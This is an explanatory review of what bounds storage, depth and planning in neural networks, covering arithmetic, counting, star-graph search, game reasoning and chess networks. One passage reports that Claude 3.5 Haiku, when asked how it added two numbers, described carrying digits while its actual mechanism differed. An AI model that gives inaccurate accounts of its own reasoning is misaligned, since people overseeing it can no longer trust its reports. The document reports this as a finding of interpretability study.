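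The October 2026 measurements by Basareh and colleagues come to 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting every parameter, for all but their smallest datasets. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible objects, so each fact carried about 14 bits and the whole dataset about 700,000. The smallest network that memorised it had roughly 320,000 parameters, 99% of them in the embedding table. The slow growth they found after better tuning therefore applies only to the remaining 1%, and total storage still rises roughly in proportion to the total number of parameters.

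These figures are precise enough to show, for example, that a network with ten million parameters cannot store the table of all products of two four-digit numbers. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so the table has 81 million entries. The largest product is just under 100 million, which takes 27 bits to write, so the full table takes about 2.2 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network can store 36 million bits, enough for about 1.3 million entries, or 1.6% of the table. Storing the whole table would take about 600 million parameters.

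Since 3.6 bits per parameter is only a lower bound, it can't prove that memorisation is impossible. But ten million 16-bit parameters contain only 160 million bits, however well training uses them. Even if the network stored a × b and b × a as one entry, it would need about 1.1 billion bits to store the remaining entries separately.

The network therefore can't memorise the table as a list, but it might still get every product right, because a short program can generate all the entries. The calculation shows that a ten-million-parameter network that answers correctly across the whole table must be computing at least some of the answers. It doesn't explain why a network fails. The network might not have learnt a multiplication procedure that it had the capacity to learn, or it might have had too few steps to carry one out.

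### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer processes all the input tokens at once. This makes them fast to train, but the number of layers stays the same however long the input is, so a longer input gives each layer more work.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this a theorem by proving that, in a single forward pass, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the circuit's depth stays constant as the input grows and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) a given number of its input bits are 1, and a circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. The theorem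 assumes that the number of bits in each internal value grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to record a position in the text. The proof replaces each layer with a circuit of constant depth, and because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

For example, suppose someone rearranges five cups a thousand times and asks where each one ended up. The obvious method follows the cups through each rearrangement in order, which takes a thousand steps. A transformer with 50 layers can't carry out that many sequential steps in one forward pass, so it would need a shortcut that handles many rearrangements in parallel. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports a widely held conjecture that no such shortcut exists within TC⁰.

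The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, so it can't be used to predict whether a given network will fail at 10 rearrangements or at 10,000. It also concerns only exact solutions, and a network without one could still be right most of the time. Finally, the conclusion that particular problems are out of reach depends on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the November 2026 proof of a related algebraic conjecture supplied no technique for separating classes of this kind.

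A predictor can infer from the theorem that, on problems like the five cups, accuracy without written reasoning should fall as the number of dependent steps grows. More training may delay the fall but can't prevent it at every length if the conjecture is right.

### What chain of thought adds

The bound doesn't apply to a network that can read its own output, since a hundred tokens of reasoning allow a hundred more passes in sequence. In the cups problem, the network can write down the new arrangement after each move, so it only has to work out one move at a time.

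*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps. If the number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 arrangements of five cups. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step. This transformer uses an idealised form of attention (the operation that combines information from different tokens) and a slight change to the standard architecture.

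A very short chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute. According to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, the transformer is still confined to TC⁰ if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, or about ten tokens for an input of a thousand. It is therefore useful for a predictor to compare the number of dependent steps in the task with the number of reasoning tokens the network may write.

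In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from reasoning in text. For each model, they fitted a curve to its success rate against the time people need for each question, and used it to estimate how long people need for questions that the model answers correctly half the time. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, this was about three minutes. An older reasoning model, o3-mini, needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning for questions that GPT-5.5 could answer half the time without any.

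The three-minute figure has doubled roughly every 373 days, though the margin of error is wide (167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing, and attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Some of the questions also test factual recall, and another language model estimated the human times for some benchmarks. Three minutes of human work also does not measure serial steps, since a network may remember an answer that a person has to work out, or do in parallel what a person does in sequence.

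### Why a bound does not predict what training will find

The storage and depth bounds describe what a network could do with the best possible parameters. They can show that a network must fail, or that it can't be using a particular method, but they can't show that it will succeed. A transformer with enough reasoning tokens could carry out any polynomial-time procedure, but that doesn't make it likely that training on internet text will produce the parameters for a particular one. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is relating these results to how real trained models behave.

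Training can fail even on simple problems. Transformers trained in the usual way to find a path through a small star-shaped graph often learn a shortcut and fail, although the same networks can learn the task when the path is written in reverse. Reversing the path changes neither the network's size nor the number of steps available, so the task was within both bounds from the start. When a task is within these bounds and longer reasoning doesn't help, a predictor should therefore suspect the training before the architecture, even if a larger network does better.

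## Errors in arithmetic and counting

An optimal agent that knows how to multiply gets every product right. Networks that answer without written working often get long products wrong and miscount long rows of identical letters. These tasks are useful for testing a diagnosis because the right answer is always known. If a network is short of some resource, the shortage should explain which digits or lengths it gets wrong, as well as why it makes errors at all.

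### One product by hand

To multiply 5,176 by 9,739, we multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which gives 16 partial products. Let a(0) be the units digit of the first number, a(1) its tens digit and so on, with b(0), b(1) and so on for the second number. The partial product a(*i*) · b(*j*) belongs in column *i* + *j*, and each column also receives a carry from the column before:

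total(*k*) = Σ a(*i*) · b(*j*) + carry(*k*), summed over all *i* + *j* = *k*,

digit(*k*) = the last digit of total(*k*), and carry(*k* + 1) = total(*k*) without its last digit.

| Column | Partial products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 6×3 + 7×9 | 81 | 5 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 6×7 + 7×3 + 1×9 | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
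| 3 | 6×9 + 7×7 + 1×3 + 5×9 | 151 | 8 | 159 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 7×9 + 1×7 + 5×3 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 1×9 + 5×7 | 44 | 10 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5×9 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 50,409,064.

A person doing long multiplication on paper writes down the partial products and carries. A network that answers without writing these down has to hold them in its internal activity. It runs a new forward pass for each digit of the answer, but the digits it has already written don't record the carries. For example, after it has written 4, 6 and 0, nothing in the text shows that the next column needs an extra 8.

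Changing one digit of a factor can also change distant digits of the product. Changing 5,176 to 5,175 changes the product to 50,399,325, so the units digit of one factor affects the hundred-thousands digit of the answer. In general, the digit in column *k* depends on every partial product in that column and the columns to its right.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, writing the answers units first. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems with only their answers, it got about 1% of products right, although 81% of individual digits were correct. If each of the eight digits had independently had an 81% chance of being correct, about 19% of products would have been right. The network quickly learnt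 columns 0 (the units), 1 and 7, then column 2, but it never learnt columns 3 to 6, so nearly every answer had a mistake in the middle.

The researchers then trained a network of the same size with a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the working between the question and the answer, but the researchers removed eight tokens of it after each pass through the data until none was left. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any working.

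To find what the ordinarily trained network lacked, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The middle digits of this network's answers did not depend on the earlier digits of the factors as they should. The successful network had learned this dependence. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results needed for each column. The researchers could also read the column totals much more accurately from its internal activity than from the other network's.

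The researchers concluded that ordinary training gets stuck. Once the network has learnt the easy digits, only the middle ones still produce a training signal, but it does not lead the network to the long-range connections it needs. To check this, they trained the same small network, without any worked examples, to predict each column's total as well as its digit. Accuracy rose to 99%.

### Why a bound on representable functions does not explain the failure

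Two-layer networks with the same number of forward passes scored 1%, 99% or 100%, depending on how the researchers trained them. Good parameters therefore existed, and using them took no extra run-time compute. The successful network had not simply stored a table of answers, since its training examples covered only about 0.1% of the possible pairs. The circuit-depth bound doesn't rule out multiplication, because multiplying numbers of any length is in TC⁰.

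The network was undertrained, but more of the same training did not raise its accuracy, even after 60 passes through the data. A network with 12 layers also scored about 1%. A much larger model may do better, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% after fine-tuning.

Knowing that the network had limited resources would have been enough to predict that it would make errors in multiplication, but not where. Predicting where also requires the table of partial products, which shows that the middle columns combine the most products and receive the largest carries. But someone who attributed the errors in those columns to the network being too small would have wrongly expected 12 layers to do better than two.

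The format of the numbers can matter just as much. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of four-digit numbers, again without written working. It got 1% of products right with no spaces between digits, but 78, 80 and 89% in three training runs with a space before each digit. The space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the last one. They found that the activity at this position encodes the carry, and that replacing it with activity from a problem with a different carry usually changed the next digit to match.

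This result is harder to interpret than that of Bai and colleagues, because each space also adds a forward pass. The spaces may have helped by giving the network more run-time compute or by making the method easier to learn. Satariyan and colleagues have not tested these explanations separately, and they ran the version without spaces only once.

The remaining errors were mostly in columns 3 and 4, and almost all were off by one. We could have predicted which columns would have errors from a limit on the work per digit, but not the size of the errors. An error of one in the carry would explain the size. A slight error in how the network represents digits would also explain it, because the network places digits in order around a circle.

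*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the long-range dependency in integer multiplication comes from writing numbers as a line of digits, rather than from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. The training numbers had at most six binary digits, but the network correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 digits long.

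This shows that the method is simple and that a tiny network can store it. However, the network was given the partial products in the grid, was trained on the correct result of every update, and could take more steps for longer numbers. A transformer given the same grid learnt the individual updates perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids. Predicting how hard a network will find a task therefore requires knowing the format, the architecture and the number of steps, as well as the task.

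### How language models add

Models trained on general text face a different situation, because most of their training does not force them to learn a reliable procedure for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four such models answer short problems like 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. (A neuron here is one of the values that a layer computes.)

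Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One responds strongly when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Many of them slightly raise the score of every answer that fits their pattern. For 226 − 68, these small contributions together make 158 the top answer, without any step that resembles borrowing from the next column. The researchers call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

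Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that fitted its pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Several heuristics usually support the same answer, which may be why the model did not fail completely when it lost one type.

Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics, on average, than those it got right, not fewer as one might expect. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. One could have predicted from a limit on capacity or training that the model would get some answers wrong, but not which ones. These models read each number up to some size as a single token, so models that read digits separately may behave differently.

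Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also doesn't add by the school method. To work out 36 + 59, it uses one path to estimate that the sum is near 92, and another to find that the last digit is 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the 1, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to its method.

The part of the model that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 also helps it predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the part for two numbers ending in 9 changes the prediction to 1998. If the model misjudged the sum's approximate size but got the last digit right, the error would be a multiple of ten. This prediction depends on knowing the mechanism, since a resource limit alone would not suggest it.

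### Why errors favour likely answers

The training goal can help predict the direction of errors even when the mechanism is unknown, as it did for the shift ciphers. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the correct output was a likely sentence, but 53% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence. When asked to count letters, it answered 30 both when there were 30 and when there were 29, and the number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

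How common the task is can also affect accuracy. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, although the calculation is no harder.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the prediction about likely answers comes from a Bayesian analysis of next-word prediction. In Bayesian terms,

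P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) · P(answer).

A network that could work out the answer with certainty would rule out every wrong answer, however common it was in text. But suppose the network counts imperfectly, and its evidence favours 29 over 30 by two to one. If 30 is five times as common in text as 29, the network should favour 30 by five to two.

We can predict from a resource limit alone that a model will sometimes miscount 29 letters. If we also consider the training goal, we can predict that the wrong answer is more likely to be 30 than 28. Of the examples here, this one best supports keeping the optimal-agent model and adding a resource limit to it.

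Reasoning reduces this effect but may not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group but 47% in the least probable. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but the gap returned when the researchers made two of the tasks harder.

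o1 also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, and sometimes when the task was rare. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but the second task took far more tokens. Accuracy alone would have hidden this difference. A predictor who assumed that the model had a fixed number of reasoning steps would have missed it too.

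### How counting breaks down

Counting identical letters requires no knowledge beyond numbers. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 models a row such as "a, a, a" and asked how many letters it contained, lengthening the row one letter at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it gives the exact answer less than half the time. The median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627, though the tests could have continued to 3,000. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 96.

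In repeated tests, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 80% at 313 letters to 20% at 345. Errors that accumulate at a steady rate can't explain so steep a drop. If the model had had the same small chance of losing count at each letter, and had been right half the time at 317 letters, its accuracy would have fallen to 80% by about 102 letters and to 20% only at about 736.

In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan proposed that models count using a limited set of internal states, like a person counting on their fingers, and start to guess when the states run out. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction in the internal activity that followed the count closely until the model began to fail at 27 letters, and then lost its regular pattern.

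The revised study weakens the case that the states simply run out. In six open-weight models, a signal in the early layers still rose with the true count beyond the limit, though less steeply than below it. In the last layer, the signal fell as the count rose. Some information about the count therefore survives but is not carried correctly into the answer. Dai and Fan now present a shared capacity for keeping track of a task as a hypothesis.

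A limited set of states would explain why the failure is sudden, but not where it occurs. Replacing the commas between the letters with section signs (§) reduced the capacity of Claude Sonnet 5 from 89 to 19. The storage and depth bounds do not locate the limit either, because a count of 3,000 takes only 12 bits and the threshold gates in TC⁰ work by counting their inputs.

A shortage of states also doesn't explain the form of many wrong answers. In 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a number exactly 100 too low, so the tens and units were correct. It also made many errors of this size when asked for the number in words, so the errors did not come from writing the final digits. They may have come from the model's reasoning.

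### What written working and tools can fix

Writing out the working can eliminate a network's failure at multiplication. The network that Satariyan and colleagues studied reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps with written working, while its best result without it was 89% after 100,000 training steps. A network can also use a program that multiplies exactly instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models may succeed at multiplication because they use such tools.

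Writing out intermediate steps helps only if each step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network that wrote all six partial products of 983 × 43 correctly, then gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its training format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and two of the training runs got no multi-digit products right. A limit on run-time compute would have predicted both the error and its location, since the final sum required the most work without any intermediate writing.

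Losing count is the failure that most clearly persists when 2026 models reason. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. A note such as "40 so far" doesn't help much when nothing distinguishes the fortieth letter from the forty-first. In 13 models that also tracked objects through a series of swaps, reasoning multiplied the number of swaps they could follow by a median of 4.6, but their counting capacity by only 1.07. The objects have names, so a model can write down where each one is and find its place again.

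A counting program would give the right total for the text it received, but the model might not copy the text correctly. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of letters into a tool call, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred letters. To avoid this, the program would have to read the original text directly.

Counting objects in images also remains unreliable in recent models. *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026) estimates that Gemini 3.7 Flash can count up to about 150 dots with 80% accuracy, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B can count only 6. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to tag each object, it missed 47 for every 100 objects and placed 45 tags where there was no object. But the total it gave matched its number of tags 95% of the time, so most of its errors came from finding the objects rather than counting them.

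## Limits on how many steps ahead a network looks

An optimal agent follows the consequences of each choice as far as they matter. To measure how many steps ahead a network looks, with or without written reasoning, researchers need problems that require looking beyond the nearest options.

A star graph is a problem of this kind. It has a centre and several branches of equal length, each a chain of numbered nodes. Suppose the centre is node 4 and the branches are 4–9–2–7, 4–1–8–5 and 4–6–3–0. The network is given the nine connections in random order, the centre, and one end node, say 5. It has to name the first node on the path from the centre to 5. Nodes 9, 1 and 6 look alike from the centre, so the solver has to trace a whole branch. The most efficient way is to work backwards from the end node. Node 5 connects to 8, 8 to 1, and 1 to 4, so the answer is 1. This takes three steps, and longer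 branches take more. An optimal agent always answers correctly, while guessing among the centre's three neighbours gives the right answer a third of the time.

### How many steps networks trace without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained networks on star graphs with two, three, four, five or ten branches. Each network trained on graphs of a single depth, had to answer at once, and learnt only from the correct first node. Because guessing works better when there are fewer branches, the researchers rescaled accuracy:

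skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *k* is the number of branches. Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect play a skill of 1. They credited a network with a depth if its skill was detectably above 0 for at least one number of branches, which is a low bar.

| Network | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
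| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer was perfect on three-step graphs with up to five branches but did no better than chance on any four-step graph. Giving it four times as many layers, or layers four times as wide, did not help. GPT-5.4's performance declined more gradually, with an average skill of 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. Without examples, it reached only five steps. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learnt from general text, might take GPT-5.4 beyond seven steps, but OpenAI does not offer it for this model.

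The course of training explains why the limit is abrupt. A network first learns to name an arbitrary neighbour of the centre, which brings its accuracy to chance level. Its accuracy then either jumps to almost 100% or stays at chance while the network memorises the training graphs. A network that traces four steps of a six-step branch still can't tell which neighbour is right, so partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy.

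Models trained on five steps stayed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. (The limit may have been nine for GPT-4o, since Xu and colleagues also report success four steps beyond its training depth.) After about 20 training updates, language models trained instead to write out the path backwards from the end node were almost perfect at twenty steps, the greatest depth tested.

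### Representing, discovering and executing a strategy

Earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. According to Xu and colleagues, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found that transformers failed completely on star graphs, while Saparov and colleagues (2025) found that even small transformers could search at least fifteen steps ahead in one forward pass.

The two groups trained their networks differently. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained theirs to write the whole path from the centre outwards. During training, the network is given the correct earlier nodes, so it can find every node after the first by looking up a single connection. It learns this shortcut and still has to guess the first node. Saparov and colleagues trained theirs on a mix of shallow and deep problems. A network that has learnt to trace two steps only has to repeat the same operation to trace three, so the shallow problems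 prepared it for the deep ones.

The results are consistent if we distinguish what a network can represent, what it learns in training and how far it can execute what it has learnt. The fifteen-step result shows that even small transformers can represent deep strategies. *The Depth Ceiling* shows that networks trained on final answers alone learn only shallow ones, but that a network can execute a strategy somewhat beyond the depth at which it learnt it.

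Xu and colleagues also tried implicit chain of thought, the method that had worked for four-digit multiplication. With two branches, the small transformer now reached six steps instead of the three it had discovered on its own, so its size had not caused the earlier limit. With three or more branches, it still stopped at three steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network's capacity, but a better sequence of training problems might also have helped.

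A shortage of training therefore explains most of these failures, though the exact number of steps each network can look ahead is less certain. GPT-4o trained on only 100 graphs for each setting, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would change much, because the failures were abrupt and larger datasets had not fixed the open models' failures. Star graphs also give unusually little credit for a partly correct plan. In many real tasks such a plan improves the answer a little, so training can improve planning gradually, and GPT-4o's limit in those tasks may not be five steps.

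### Search trees in written reasoning

Writing out its reasoning lets a model follow a line of play much further, but the model may not base its choice of move on what it wrote. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this with a tournament of 1,404 games of four-in-a-row between 27 language models. Two players take turns to claim any empty cell on a board of four rows and nine columns until one has four in a line. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, the researchers had GPT-5 convert 9,696 pieces of reasoning into search trees, which list the moves considered, the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on. A person also converted 140 of the same texts, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of cases.

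The deepest line in a model's reasoning averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 plies, depending on the model, where a ply is a single move by one side. Earlier research had put people at four to six plies in the same game, with experts looking further ahead than beginners. The comparison is rough, because that research inferred people's depth from their moves, while Chen and colleagues read the models' depth from text. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for this, depth had no detectable effect on winning.

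To find which parts of a tree determined the move, they fitted four simple models of the choice. Each used the same kind of score *h* for a position, based on how central a player's pieces were and how many unblocked lines of two, three or four the player had. The myopic model scores the position immediately after each candidate move. The full-tree model scores the ends of the written lines and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best continuation. The discount model mixes the two. When the opponent is about to move in position *s*, it gives the position the value

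V(*s*) = (1 − γ) · *h*(*s*) + γ · min V(*s*′),

where *s*′ runs over the replies in the tree and γ is between 0 (myopic) and 1 (full tree). The last model ignores the tree and scores every legal move.

Suppose move A scores 5 at once but −2 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 3 at once and 2 after the reply. The myopic model ranks A higher, and the full-tree model ranks B higher. The discount model switches from A to B when γ rises above 1/3.

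For all 13 language models with enough data, the myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model, and the fitted γ was close to zero. On turns where only one of the two was right, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The earlier research on people found the opposite.

Chen and colleagues then deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice on 32 to 60% of turns. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move instead changed it on at most 1.2%. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed on 2.5 to 4.5% of turns. Also putting back the paragraphs about moves further ahead reduced this rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

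The models evidently did not need the deeper lines when they chose a move. Those lines may still have mattered earlier, because one of the restored paragraphs could contain a verdict, such as "this wins", that the model had reached by looking further ahead. The myopic model also takes some account of the future, because its score counts threats. For example, an opponent with three in a line and an open fourth cell will win on the next move. Models whose fitted scores gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

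The study covers one game, and most of the models date from 2025. For many of the strongest models, companies publish only summaries of the reasoning, so Chen and colleagues could not test those models this way.

### How far ahead language models plan their own text

A language model may also plan the text it is about to write. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in its written reasoning. When the task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. When the task was to say whether two points lie on the same loop, the probe could predict the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. On simpler questions, the activity contained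 a rough hint of the answer much earlier.

The models scored close to chance on both of the harder tasks when they had to answer without reasoning, so they needed the written steps. But it isn't a sign of bad planning that the answer appears late, because a person who goes through the digits one at a time also doesn't know whether the total is even until the last one.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore count a model as planning a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to write it later and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an".

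Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Failing to predict the coming word doesn't fully explain this, because in a similar task models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen found the internal features that represented the planned word. Switching them off made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold made "an" more likely where the model had failed. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they had a weak version of the same mechanism.

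Rhymes require a longer plan. The larger Qwen3 models completed a couplet with a correct rhyme more than half the time, but they seldom shaped the earlier words of the line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes that predict the rhyme from activity at the line break before the second line. The advantage of these probes over probes at the first word of that line grew from 0.11 in a Gemma-3 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in one with 27 billion.

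The Qwen3 models are small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the rhyming word in advance and wrote the line to fit it. The short horizon of the Qwen3 models is therefore a poor guide to what leading models do.

### Chess networks that play without search

Chess programs usually search, trying out moves and replies and scoring the positions that result. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could learn to play without this search. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to score every legal move in positions from ten million human games, and trained transformers to predict the 15.3 billion scores. To choose a move, the network predicts a score for each legal move and plays the one with the highest, without explicitly working through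 the replies.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It earned an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the common label "grandmaster" for networks like this because nobody has tested them in slow games.

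Almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data, so the network can't be playing from memory. Search still adds a great deal to its playing strength. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela Chess Zero had a rating of 2292 when its move-choosing network played alone and 2858 with 400 simulations of search per move. With a gap of 566 points, the network alone would score about 4% against the searching version.

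The number of layers matters too, as one would expect if the network works some moves out in sequence. With the total number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16, but 32 layers brought no further gain. (A network with four layers did worse than the one with two, so the trend is not smooth.)

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) provides more direct evidence that Leela's network looks ahead. On puzzles that the network solves, the researchers replaced the activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. Replacing the activity on the square to which the player would move on the third ply, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on the network's first move. The researchers also found a component that passes information from that square back to the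 square of the first move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies. The signs of lookahead weakened with distance and varied with the type of position, and the seventh ply seemed to be near the limit. The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, although probes found some information about them. This makes it doubtful that the network does anything like an ordinary search, which has to consider each reply.

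A network that looks ahead does not always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. These puzzles also showed the signs of lookahead. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves by the player. In most cases the network had replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

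The search that produces Leela's training targets gave the winning move 93% of the weight on average when the researchers ran it, so the training goal was not at fault. The researchers then altered the network's activity so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A learnt preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games, had apparently overridden the solution.

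A newer Leela network has similar lapses. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a position where the network gave a probability of 28.8% to a move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8% to another move. They traced this to the network giving too much weight to defence.

Further training can correct some of these errors. Miłosz and colleagues had a Leela network play against itself without search for about 2,000 training steps, and its accuracy on forced mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%. Before this training, the winning move was the network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. A network trained on puzzles alone improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play, so puzzle accuracy is an unreliable measure of how well a network plays.

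### What a depth-limited agent model predicts correctly

A depth-limited agent model corrects for bounded rationality by assuming that the agent looks only *d* steps ahead, then guesses or relies on a rough score. The predictor can take *d* from a separate test or fit it to behaviour, though fitting it raises other problems.

This correction works well for fine-tuned language models on star graphs. It predicts that depth will matter much more than the size of the graph, and GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three steps (31 nodes) but failed on graphs with two branches of six (13 nodes). If we add that the agent works backwards from the end node, the model also predicts which errors will occur. An agent that runs out of steps will stop partway along the correct branch, whereas one that searched outwards from the centre would guess among the neighbours. When Qwen 2.5-7B, trained on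 three steps, was tested on deeper graphs, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch. The value of *d* still has to come from a network with the same training and the same permission to write, since it can be five, eight or at least twenty for the same task. The model also doesn't explain why the small transformer failed with ten branches, because those graphs were only three steps deep.

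In four-in-a-row, a limit of one ply predicts the models' choices better than the whole tree of moves in their written reasoning does. A predictor who set *d* to the depth of that reasoning would therefore overestimate how far ahead the models look. For language models without written reasoning, a very short limit correctly predicts that they answer at near-chance accuracy when asked whether a digit occurs an even number of times, and that small Qwen3 models tend to write "a" before "accountant".

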